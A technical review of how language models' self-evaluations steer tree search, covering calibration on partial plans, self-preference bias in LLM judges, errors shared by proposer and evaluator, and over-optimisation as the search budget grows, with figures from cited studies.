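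In LATS, even a constant error can change which states the search favors. LATS counts the model's own value estimate as a state's first visit, then averages in real rewards from later visits. If the model overrates every state by 0.6, the error raises the average of a state with ten visits by 0.06 and that of a sibling with two visits by 0.30. This gives the less-tested sibling an advantage of 0.24 unrelated to its quality. If the model underrates every state, untested states are at a disadvantage, and the search may take a long time to test a good one.

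### How points for verdicts magnify overconfidence

Tree of Thoughts scores a state with one "sure" and two "impossible" verdicts higher than a state with three middle verdicts, so a single overconfident verdict outweighs two that contradict it.

Basing the points on measured success rates could reverse that order. Suppose 60% of "sure" verdicts, 30% of middle ones and 5% of "impossible" ones went to states that could still reach the goal. The first state would then average (0.60 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.23, and the second 0.30.

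Occasional mistakes can also fill the search with dead ends. Suppose the model wrongly rates a dead end "sure" in one verdict out of ten, about as often as GPT-4 accepted wrong finished answers to Game of 24 in Stechly and colleagues' tests. If the verdicts are independent, a dead end judged three times gets at least one "sure" 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). Among 20 dead ends, about five would then outrank every state without a "sure", enough to take all five places in the search. Using five verdicts per state instead of three would raise the 27% to 41%.

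The risk is smaller if the model has to support each "sure" rating with an equation that works, but most planning tasks have no equivalent proof for a partial plan.

### How well calibrated are models on unfinished plans?

Few researchers have measured calibration on partial plans. The closest test on recent models is in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. When a run was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, another agent built on the same model read the work so far and estimated the chance of success. It could inspect the code but not run it.

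| Model | Runs that succeeded | Average estimate at 25%, 50%, 75% | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.32, 0.32, 0.19 | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.65, 0.58, 0.54 | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.31, 0.19, 0.21 | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

All three models were much too optimistic early on. Their estimates fell as the work went on, but by about the same amount in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. GPT-5.2-Codex therefore became better calibrated but no better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. By the last checkpoint, Claude Opus 4.5 had become too pessimistic.

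If confidence generally fell with depth, it would do little harm to a search that compares siblings, since they are at the same depth. It would do more harm to a search that chooses among all open states, as Li and colleagues' does, because shallow states would look better simply for being shallow. A fixed pruning threshold of 0.5 would keep the average Claude Opus 4.5 state a quarter of the way through but prune the average state halfway through.

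These AUROC figures compare runs on different tasks, but a tree search has to compare alternatives within one task. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) measured the two separately. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, carried out household tasks in the text game ALFWorld and, after each action, stated how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. Its ECE was 0.419 over all steps and 0.277 over the first three.

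In those first three steps, the model's confidence separated tasks it tended to solve from tasks it tended to fail quite well (AUROC 0.825). It separated successful from failed attempts at the same task much less well (AUROC 0.606), though this second figure comes from only 20 tasks and its margin of error extends almost to chance. Knowing that a task is hard may help an agent decide whether to start it, but doesn't help a search choose between branches of that task.

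Hathidara then trained the model to predict its own results. The overall ECE fell to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the version, but no version became detectably better at comparing attempts at the same ALFWorld task. Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare, so the model became more like evaluator B in the example above. Neither Hathidara nor Kaddour and colleagues used the estimates in a tree search.

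The most precise measurements of miscalibration concern trained evaluators, which are separate models that score steps of mathematical reasoning. Park and colleagues had language models finish each partial solution many times and compared the actual success rate with the evaluator's score. On MATH500, one leading evaluator's expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.10 when Qwen-2.5-7B finished the solutions to 0.28 when Llama-3.2-1B did. On harder competition problems, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.51. Most of the errors were overestimates of the success rate.

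Part of the problem is that such an evaluator has no information about which model will continue the solution. In self-evaluation, the same model is both proposer and evaluator, which could in principle make the prediction easier. Testing whether it does would require the same kind of measurement, with many continuations from each state.

### Does reinforcement learning damage calibration?

Most recent models go through reinforcement learning late in training, often with a reward for each correct answer. Theory gives good reason to expect this to make them overconfident. Suppose a model cannot tell apart a set of questions, and A is the right answer to 60% of them. If it is trained to reproduce the correct answers, it learns to give A a probability of 0.6, but if it is trained to maximize reward, it learns to choose A every time because that gets the most reward, so the probability of A approaches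 1.

If nothing in training rewards variety, a model can maximise its expected reward by giving all its probability to a single correct response. Xie, Liu and Yao make this argument, and Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. The argument applies most directly to the probability of an answer. A self-assigned value is usually a separate verdict or rating, which the reward may affect only indirectly.

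Xie, Liu and Yao found that Qwen3-4B had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.163 across seven benchmarks, which fell to 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good output). They attribute the original error to the reinforcement learning in Qwen3's training, but they did not test the model from before that stage. More reinforcement learning lowered the ECE slightly, to 0.135. They explain this drop by higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between the model's accuracy and its overconfident scores without making the scores more cautious. The fine-tuning examples came from the same seven tasks, so the error may be higher than 0.034 on new ones.

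Before-and-after comparisons give better evidence. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning and tested it on competition maths. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They measured overconfidence using only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, so that rising accuracy wouldn't hide it, and the error in those bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The variance of the confidences fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, which means the standard deviation fell from about 0.08 to 0.03. If the spread of a model's scores for sibling states shrank in the same proportion, UCT would behave as if the exploration weight w had more than doubled.

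In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA questions and had it state its confidence in each answer. Training's effect on calibration depended on the task. On HotPotQA, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In both cases, AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, so the trained model's confidence carried no information about which answers were right, which is worse for a search than poor calibration.

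All three studies tested small models on finished answers. They make it plausible that reinforcement learning distorts the scores of partial plans, but do not show how much.

### Why scoring a state repeatedly doesn't remove bias

Averaging several scores for the same state reduces the random part of the error but leaves the systematic part, or bias. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, derives this for language models that judge finished answers, and the same arithmetic applies to states. If a state's score has bias b and random variation with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of an average of m independent scores is

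b² + σ²/m.

With b = 0.3 and σ = 0.2, the typical error (the square root of this quantity) is 0.36 for one score, 0.32 for three and 0.30 for a hundred, and more scores cannot bring it below 0.3.

A bias shared by every sibling doesn't change their order. Miscalibration harms the search when the model overrates some kinds of state more than others, such as plans with long and confident explanations. Suppose a good state has a value of 0.5 and no bias, while a worse one has a value of 0.3 and a bias of 0.3, so its scores average 0.6. With normally distributed variation of the same size as before, the good state wins 36% of comparisons based on one score each, 27% with three scores each, and 13% with ten. Here, more scoring makes the search more likely to choose the worse state, because the good state wins only through random variation, which averaging reduces.

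Measures of agreement have the same weakness. RAP and LATS score answers or actions higher when the model produces them repeatedly. Mouzouni shows that if the model's most likely answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes that answer increasingly certain to be the most common one.

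## Does a model favour its own plans?

Self-preference is an evaluator's tendency to score its own output higher than its quality warrants. When one model both writes and scores every plan in a search tree, a self-preference that raises all the scores equally does not change which branch wins. Such a bias also cancels out when the model votes among five of its own drafts, as in Tree of Thoughts.

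An equal bonus can still do harm in a few situations. With a bonus of 0.2, a model's own plan with a value of 0.5 scores 0.7 and beats a person's plan with a value of 0.6. If the search stops once a plan scores 0.8, the same bonus lets it accept one of the model's plans with a value of only 0.6. On a scale that ends at 10, like the one in LATS, a bonus of two points turns scores of 7, 8 and 9 into 9, 10 and 10, so the best two states tie.

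Bias in a model's evaluation of its own plans usually affects the search only if it differs between branches. It can differ even if the model has no preference for its own work, for instance when one branch has more familiar wording or rests on a mistake that the evaluator also makes.

### Can a model recognise its own text?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) investigated whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. They then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person, and asked it in separate prompts which summary was better and which it had written.

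GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all showed some preference for their own summaries. After training on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so with over 90% accuracy. Across the differently trained versions, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

Authorship labels also affected the models' choices on at least one of the two collections. When the researchers swapped the labels there, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled as their own, although another author had written it. An agent that mixes its own plans with a user's might therefore do better to leave them unlabelled.

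A model seems to need someone else's text for comparison in order to recognise its own. When GPT-4 saw one summary at a time, it hardly ever identified any as its own, even those it had written. Most tree searches score states one at a time, and those that compare states usually compare text written by the same model.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for quality, so a model might have preferred its own summaries because they were better. Quality can't be the whole explanation, though. If two models each prefer their own summary on 60% of articles, both must do so on at least 20% of the same articles, and the researchers did find such overlaps.

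### Familiar wording

A model may also overrate text that it finds predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when the model gives each token a higher probability. It is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared how models and people chose between the same pairs of chatbot replies. Four of the six open models they analysed favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did. For those four, it made little difference whether the model had written the reply itself. Versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did.

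A bias toward routine steps can lead a model to rank a routine step above a better but unusual one, even when it wrote both. A bonus for the model's own writing would cancel out within such a tree, because both steps would receive it.

If the evaluator favours familiar steps, some designs would count familiarity twice. For example, self-evaluation guided beam search combines the evaluator's score for a step with the proposer's probability for it, and both would be higher for a familiar step.

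The effect may be smaller in a tree than in the chatbot data, which included replies from many models. The proposer generates all the candidates in a tree, so they should all be fairly familiar to it. In Game of 24, where a state is a short list of numbers, there is little wording to prefer. A preference for likely steps is also not always a mistake. In RAP's Blocksworld tests, an action's probability was the most useful single reward.

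### Are the model's own answers simply better?

A strong model should often prefer its own answers because they are often better. Studies that compare a model's choices with people's can mistake this preference for bias. Wataoka and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other reply. The researchers treat the difference, 0.52, as a measure of GPT-4's self-preference.

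A perfect judge could score even worse on this measure if people sometimes choose wrongly. Suppose GPT-4's reply is truly better in 95% of pairs, and people pick the worse reply 10% of the time. People will then prefer the other reply in 14% of pairs, and be wrong in about two thirds of those. A perfect judge would agree with people in 32% of the pairs where they prefer the other reply and 99% of the pairs where they prefer GPT-4's, so its measured bias would be 0.67. People prefer GPT-4's reply in 86% of pairs in this example, close to the 88% in the real data.

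Questions with known answers avoid this problem. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models in maths, factual knowledge and programming. The researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When the strongest Qwen and Llama models preferred their own answer, that answer was correct 95% to 97% of the time on MATH500 and 81% to 89% of the time on the factual knowledge and programming benchmarks. Models that solved more problems were better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks.

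The same models did badly when their own answer was wrong. Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its answer in 86% of these cases on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU, the test of factual knowledge. The two results are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a model is right in 96 of 100 pairs, and prefers its own answer in 95 of those and in three of the four where it is wrong. Then it is right in 95 of the 98 pairs where it prefers its own answer, but it still prefers its own answer in 75% of the pairs where it is wrong.

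The second figure is more worrying for tree search, because search can help most on problems where the model's first attempt is usually wrong, as GPT-4's was in Game of 24. Chen and colleagues had each model give its most probable answer, or close to it. Their result may therefore carry over to a tree where the model must choose between its usual wrong answer and a rarer right one, although they did not test that.

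### Blind spots shared by proposer and evaluator

A model can approve its own mistakes without recognising the work as its own. Suppose an agent has to plan visits to a museum and a market on Monday and Tuesday. The market is open both days. The museum closes on Mondays, but the model has incorrectly learned that it closes on Tuesdays.

| Branch | Plan | Result | Self-assigned value |
|---|---|---|---|
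| A | Museum on Monday, market on Tuesday | Fails | 0.9 |
| B | Market on Monday, museum on Tuesday | Succeeds | 0.1 |

The model wrote both branches, so any bonus it gives its own plans cancels out. The search still chooses A because the evaluator uses the same wrong closing day for the museum as the proposer. Scoring the plans again would give much the same result, but looking up the museum's opening hours could correct the error in both roles.

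This is a correlated error, meaning that the proposer and evaluator both go wrong because they share knowledge and training. Suppose each has a probability p of being wrong about a given fact, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The probability that both are wrong is

p² + ρ·p(1 − p).

If the proposer and the evaluator are each wrong 20% of the time, both are wrong 4% of the time when their errors are independent, 12% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 20% when it is 1. Using a different model as the evaluator lowers the risk only to the extent that its errors differ from the proposer's, and models trained on similar text may make similar errors.

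#### Separating authorship from error

Blind spots could explain why models so often back their own wrong answers. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by measuring how strongly a judge preferred its own wrong or inferior answer to a better one, then repeating the measurement with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question. They counted the preference as self-preference only if it was stronger for the judge's own answer.

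They applied the control to four earlier experimental designs, including those of Panickssery and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which studied self-preference on open-ended tasks. Over 37,448 comparisons, judges chose other models' bad answers nearly as often as their own. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods would have measured.

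On MATH500, Llama-3.1-70B gave its own wrong answers an average 28% probability of being the better answer, compared with 30% for other models' wrong answers. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 showed the opposite of self-preference, giving its own inferior summaries 49% and other models' inferior summaries 67%.

Some larger models kept a clear bias. Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers over other models' by 20 percentage points on MATH500 and 19 on MMLU, and Llama-3.3-70B did so by 23 points on MMLU. These figures come from only 20 to 58 questions each, because strong models make few mistakes.

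Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of the apparent self-preference to uncertainty about questions that the judge could not answer well itself. In a search, repeated scoring would average out some of the errors an evaluator makes by guessing, but not those caused by false beliefs it shares with the planner. The averages can't distinguish these two kinds of error, since a judge could approve 50% of wrong answers by guessing on every question or by confidently approving half of them.

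If shared misconceptions were the main cause, other models' answers should do better when they contain the same mistake as the judge's. An analysis of only such answers gave results consistent with the main analysis, but with more statistical uncertainty. This gives no sign that specific shared mistakes are the main cause, but it doesn't rule this out.

The part of the bias that the control removes is more dangerous for tree search than the part that remains. The control removes the evaluator's tendency to overrate wrong answers regardless of who wrote them, which can lead it to choose the wrong branch. The remaining part, a bonus for the model's own answers, would cancel out because the model wrote every branch.

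Results with the control also cast doubt on a proposed remedy, having models reason in writing before they give a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that models backed their own wrong answers less often when they did this. When Roytburg and colleagues applied the control, the effects were inconsistent, and reasoning first often increased the self-preference of Qwen models.

### Persuasive explanations in the state

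A state may contain both a step and the proposer's reasons for it. In LATS, the evaluator's input includes the agent's earlier thoughts as well as its actions and observations. If branch A in the museum example includes "The museum closes on Tuesdays, so go there first", that explanation could make the evaluator more likely to approve the plan, and branch A could then score higher than a branch with a better plan but a weaker explanation.

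How much of the proposer's writing reaches the evaluator depends on how a design represents its states. In Game of 24, Tree of Thoughts keeps only the remaining numbers, so the evaluator doesn't receive the proposer's reasoning. In its creative writing task, the model votes on whole plans and passages, and their style could affect the vote.

The evidence for this effect is indirect. In the tests of CodeLlama-13B described earlier, adding an explanation raised the scores of programs that no longer worked. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a preference for certain styles of persuasion, acquired late in training, may explain why self-preference persisted on MMLU, but they did not test this. Removing the explanations could make evaluation worse, since they sometimes contain the calculation or fact that the evaluator needs to check. Scoring the same states with and without their explanations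 would show which effect is larger.

### Do recent models favour themselves?

Studies of newer models find biases both for and against a model's own output. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored the answers out of 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. In a check on cases chosen to be close, this rule matched human judgements of equal quality 79.8% of the time.

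Each model then chose twice between its own answer and an equally good one, with the order reversed the second time. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74% of pairs. When it compared equally good answers by other models, it chose a designated answer both times in 43% of pairs. Subtracting this baseline gives a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer both times in 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%, for a bias of −0.23.

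Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a bias close to zero. Models that wrote better answers did not reliably judge more fairly. Bias differed even between related models, at +0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and +0.02 for the earlier DeepSeek-V3-0324.

The baseline doesn't separate self-preference from a general preference for a style, though. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so a judge can choose it at most about half the time on average. A judge that always writes the longest answer and always picks the longer one would choose its own answer in 100% of pairs and the designated one in 50%, for a bias of +0.5, without favouring its own work as such. In a tree, a preference for long answers matters only if some branches are longer than others.

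Yang and colleagues reduced the bias with a more structured prompt. The judge chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these was selected. This lowered the bias by 31.5% on average in four models that strongly favoured their own answers. Having the judge explain its reasoning before choosing sometimes raised the bias slightly, which is another reason to doubt that reasoning first reliably reduces it.

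#### General strictness and leniency

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that some models scored their own work low. Five models wrote explanations of the payment risks posed by different types of merchant, then scored all five sets out of 10. The researchers compared each model's score for its own set with the average from the other four. GPT-5.1 scored its own work 0.33 points lower than the others did, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.31 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored theirs higher, by 0.77 and 0.71 points.

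Hiding the authors' names reduced these differences by 26% on average but never reversed their direction. Some of the differences reflect how strictly a model scores all work, including its own. Claude, for example, scored GPT-5.1's work 0.33 points below the other judges' average, much as it did its own work. If a model is equally strict with all its own plans, that strictness cancels out when the tree search compares them, just as an equal bonus would.

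Twenty-six payment experts also scored the same explanations, and the models' scores were on average 0.46 points higher than the experts'. GPT-5.1's apparently harsh score for its own work was only 0.01 below the experts' average, while Gemini's score for its own work was 1.14 above it. These results come from one specialised task and one set of explanations per model, so they may not show how the models judge their own work in general.

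### Accepting a finished plan too early

A model's strictness or leniency matters when a search uses its score to decide when to stop. In the merchant study, GPT-5.1 gave its own explanations 8.80 and the experts gave them 8.81, while Gemini gave its own 9.34 and the experts gave them 8.20. A rule that accepted self-scores of at least 9 would have accepted Gemini's explanations and rejected GPT-5.1's, although the experts rated GPT-5.1's higher.

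Relying on a model's scores of its own work can go wrong in self-refinement, where the model repeatedly criticises and revises its own draft. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested self-refinement on translation, mathematical reasoning and a writing task. The program kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version.

A graduate student scored 50 Yoruba-to-English examples per model before refinement and after ten rounds, on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is a perfect translation. The table shows how far each model's scores exceeded the student's.

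| Model | Before refinement | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in any model's translations. In one example, the original was about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes. GPT-4 translated this as four rats without diabetes that had developed it, and both GPT-4 and the human scored the translation at −11. After two revisions that changed little except the wording, the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 rated the translation perfect. An agent that stopped at a perfect score would have returned it.

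Xu and colleagues call the gap between the two scores "self-bias", but they did not check how the models score translations written by others. Some of the gap may come from leniency towards any translation, which would also end a search too early.

Self-refinement follows one draft at a time instead of comparing branches. Its closest counterpart in tree search is an agent that stops when its own value estimate reaches a threshold, as Li and colleagues' research agent does. In LATS, by contrast, the environment determines whether an attempt has succeeded, so an inflated score may waste effort but won't make the agent accept a failed plan.

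### From finished answers to partial plans

All of these studies had models judge finished text, and most compared a model's own text with someone else's. The findings on authorship therefore give little evidence about how a model chooses between two of its own partial plans. The effects of familiar wording and false knowledge seem more likely to apply to partial plans, since neither depends on the text being finished.

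With partial plans, shared knowledge can also make a self-assigned value more accurate, because a state's value depends on how the proposer would continue from it. Suppose the agent in the museum example has so far planned only to visit the market on Monday. This is a good start, but a proposer that has wrongly learned that the museum closes on Tuesdays may never add the museum visit. The state's value for that proposer is therefore low, and an evaluator with the same error is right to score it low. However, that evaluator also wrongly gives a high score to the plan that starts with the museum. An evaluator that had the correct closing day would avoid that mistake but might overestimate the proposer's chance of finishing the plan that starts with the market.

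The best evidence on how much this matters would come from comparing searches that differ only in their evaluator. In the program-writing tests described earlier, tree search scored higher on two of the three datasets when GPT-3.5 was the evaluator than when CodeLlama-13B was. But GPT-3.5 was also the more accurate evaluator, so the gains don't show that CodeLlama-13B favoured its own mistakes.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each served as both proposer and evaluator on Game of 24, so the results can be roughly corrected for ability. The two runs with the same model in both roles solved 93 games between them, and the two mixed runs solved 95. If the proposer's and evaluator's abilities add up, using the same model for both lowered the score by about one game in 100, with a margin of error of about nine games. The two models also come from the same developer and may miss many of the same errors. A more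 direct test would keep the proposer and search budget fixed and compare self-evaluation with an equally accurate evaluator from an unrelated model family.

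## Does more search make the errors worse?

A search that examines more plans is more likely to find a good one, but also more likely to find a bad one that the evaluator overrates. A larger search budget can therefore improve the plan the search returns, leave it unchanged or make it worse. The outcome depends on the kind of errors the evaluator makes and on how the search uses the extra budget.

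### The optimizer's curse

An evaluator can be right on average and still overrate the plan that scores highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, attribute this to selection, because a plan is more likely to score highest if its error is positive. Suppose three plans are all worth zero, and each score has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest score averages 0.85. With 30 plans, it averages about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of the paper.

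A choice can be right even when its score is inflated. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time, but the winning estimate is 0.54 too high on average.

Now suppose that the plans differ in quality, and that each plan's score is the sum of its true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. On average, the best-scoring of 5 plans then has a score of 1.64 and a true quality of 0.82. With 100 plans, these averages rise to 3.55 and 1.77, so both the overstatement and the true quality more than double. A perfect evaluator would find a plan with an average true quality of 2.51 among the 100, so the errors waste part of the search but don't make it counterproductive.

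The inflated score does matter if the agent acts on its size. Suppose the agent accepts any plan that scores at least 3. The chance of finding one is 8% among 5 plans and 82% among 100, but a plan that scores exactly 3 is worth only 1.5 on average, however many plans were searched. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post that shares the paper's name, describes the same problem in decision trees. Picking the better-looking option at each decision and averaging the estimates for the chosen options overstates the value of the whole tree, even if the decisions are sound.

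### When does true quality stop rising?

Over-optimisation means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that true quality stops rising or starts to fall. This doesn't happen in the example above because very large errors are so rare. A score of 4 is about 55 times as likely to come from a quality of 2 and an error of 2 as from a quality of 0 and an error of 4. A very high score therefore usually reflects some real quality.

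More search can make the chosen plans worse if the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of personal wealth, extreme values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve, so the most likely explanation for a very high score can be one huge error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average quality of plans scoring above a threshold falls back to that of an unselected plan as the threshold rises. They also prove that if the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier post on the same result, shows that in the heavy-tailed case quality can rise under mild selection before it falls.

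Kwa and colleagues also tested the scores of two separately trained reward models, which predict how much people would like a text. Most tests suggested light tails, and one was ambiguous. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes picking the best of n answers as a fairly gentle form of selection. It shows that the expected top score grows no faster than a power of log n for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, and concludes that severe collapse does not occur.

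Heavy-tailed errors are probably not the main danger for self-evaluation, because models usually score plans as probabilities or marks out of ten, and a bounded scale limits how large an error can be. But a bounded scale also makes the errors depend on a plan's quality, since a plan with no chance of success can only be overrated and one that is certain to succeed can only be underrated.

#### Rare plans that fool the evaluator

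Errors concentrated in unusual plans can produce the same rise and fall. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is a trap, which the evaluator scores above every ordinary plan even though it is worth zero. The other plans are as in the earlier example.

| Plans compared | True quality of the top plan, no traps | Chance that a trap is present | True quality of the top plan, with traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.5% | 0.82 |
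| 20 | 1.32 | 2% | 1.29 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |

A test of the evaluator on a few hundred typical plans could easily miss the traps, and small searches would rarely run into them. A search over 1,000 plans does barely better than a search over five.

The top-scoring plan can even be worse than a random one if the evaluator's errors are larger for bad plans. Suppose half of all plans are routine, with a value and score of 0.5. The other half are unusual, with a value of 0.3, and the evaluator scores them at 0.6 or 0 with equal probability. The evaluator is right on average about both groups, and a random plan has an average value of 0.4. With ten plans to choose from, there is about a 94% chance that at least one scores 0.6, in which case the search picks an unusual plan with a value of 0.3.

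A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argues that dependence of this kind is the normal case. People choose a measure because it works in familiar situations, but strong selection leads to unfamiliar situations where it may fail. The reviewer's example is a smiling face, which usually indicates a happy person, but not in a world full of lifelike dummies. For a language model that evaluates its own plans, a trap might be a plan based on a false belief that the model holds both when it proposes the plan and when it evaluates it.

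### Selection at every step

Beam search uses the evaluator at every step, whereas picking among finished answers uses it only once. Each choice in beam search determines which states the proposer will continue from.

The selection therefore compounds. Picking the best of 8 finished plans can make any particular plan at most 8 times as likely as it would be without selection. Picking the best of 8 options at each of ten steps can make a particular plan up to 8^10, or about a billion, times as likely, even though the search generates only 80 steps. This lets a tree search find solutions that the proposer would almost never write in one attempt, as well as equally rare traps, provided that each step towards them scores well.

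A larger budget can make the selection stricter or more lenient. If the search generates 100 options per step instead of 10 but still keeps 5, a state has to rank in the top 5% to survive instead of the top half. If it generates 100 and keeps 50, more good states survive the evaluator's mistakes, but continuing all 50 takes more compute.

Suppose 10% of the options at some step are good and score 0.7, 5% are traps and score 0.9, and the rest score lower. A search that generates 64 options and keeps the 8 with the highest scores will keep, on average, about three traps and five good options. A search that generates 160 will produce about eight traps, enough to fill all 8 places, even though it also generates more good options.

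### Experiments with larger budgets

Most experiments that vary the search budget use an evaluator trained for the purpose instead of self-evaluation. The idea of over-optimisation in language models comes from 2022 research by Gao and colleagues on separately trained reward models. According to Kwa and colleagues, that research found that true performance begins to fall when training to maximise a learned reward takes a model too far from its starting point. The research by Gao and colleagues did not involve search trees.

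Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested beam search on maths problems with the proposers Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. Each evaluator started as a copy of the proposer and was then trained separately, either to predict whether a partial solution would reach the right answer or to judge whether a step was correct. The search kept between 1 and 32 partial solutions, chosen from eight times as many candidates. Yu and colleagues compared beam search with the same number of independent attempts, and counted a problem as solved if any finished solution was correct.

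The next table shows beam search's lead over independent attempts, in percentage points, on the MATH benchmark with DeepSeekMath 7B. Level 5 is the hardest.

| Evaluator's training target | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Final outcome | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
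| Correctness of each step | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Correctness of each step | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

At every level, beam search was ahead with one finished solution but behind with 32. The comparison favored beam search, which generated about eight times as many steps per finished solution. The gap was wider when the researchers left the hardest problems out of the training data and tested on them. On those problems, beam search trailed by 32.8 points with 32 solutions and the outcome-trained evaluator.

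As the search kept more partial solutions, it generally solved more problems, but the number rose more slowly than it did with independent attempts. When Yu and colleagues kept eight partial solutions and increased only the number of candidates, the results stopped improving and in some cases declined. This selection is harsher because a smaller share of candidates survives, and the decline is what we would expect from over-optimisation.

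To find the cause, the researchers had the proposer complete each partial solution several times, and counted the partial solution as valid if any completion was correct. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the outcome-trained evaluator, every step had produced at least one valid partial solution, but at some step the search had kept none. This happened most often when valid partial solutions were scarce, as they tend to be on hard problems.

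Counting a problem as solved if any solution is correct favours independent attempts, because it ignores that an agent without a reliable goal test must choose one answer. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured the accuracy of the returned answer on 23 sets of maths problems. The proposer was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the evaluator was a separately trained model that scores steps.

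| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring of 8 finished solutions | 72.7% |
| Most common answer among 8 | 71.4% |
| Beam search, 4 states kept | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Best of 6 options at each step | 71.6% |
| Best of 20 options at each step | 71.2% |
| Always expand the highest-scoring state in the tree | 46.0% |

None of the tree searches beat choosing among eight finished solutions, although the searches generated much more text. Raising the number of options per step from 6 to 20 made no useful difference. Higher accuracy was possible with the same proposer, since at least one of its eight solutions was correct 79.8% of the time.

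Always expanding the highest-scoring state gave by far the worst result. That method compares every open state in the tree, so a single overrated state can misdirect the search. But it also stopped at the first finished solution, whereas most of the other methods compared several, so selection errors may not explain the whole gap.

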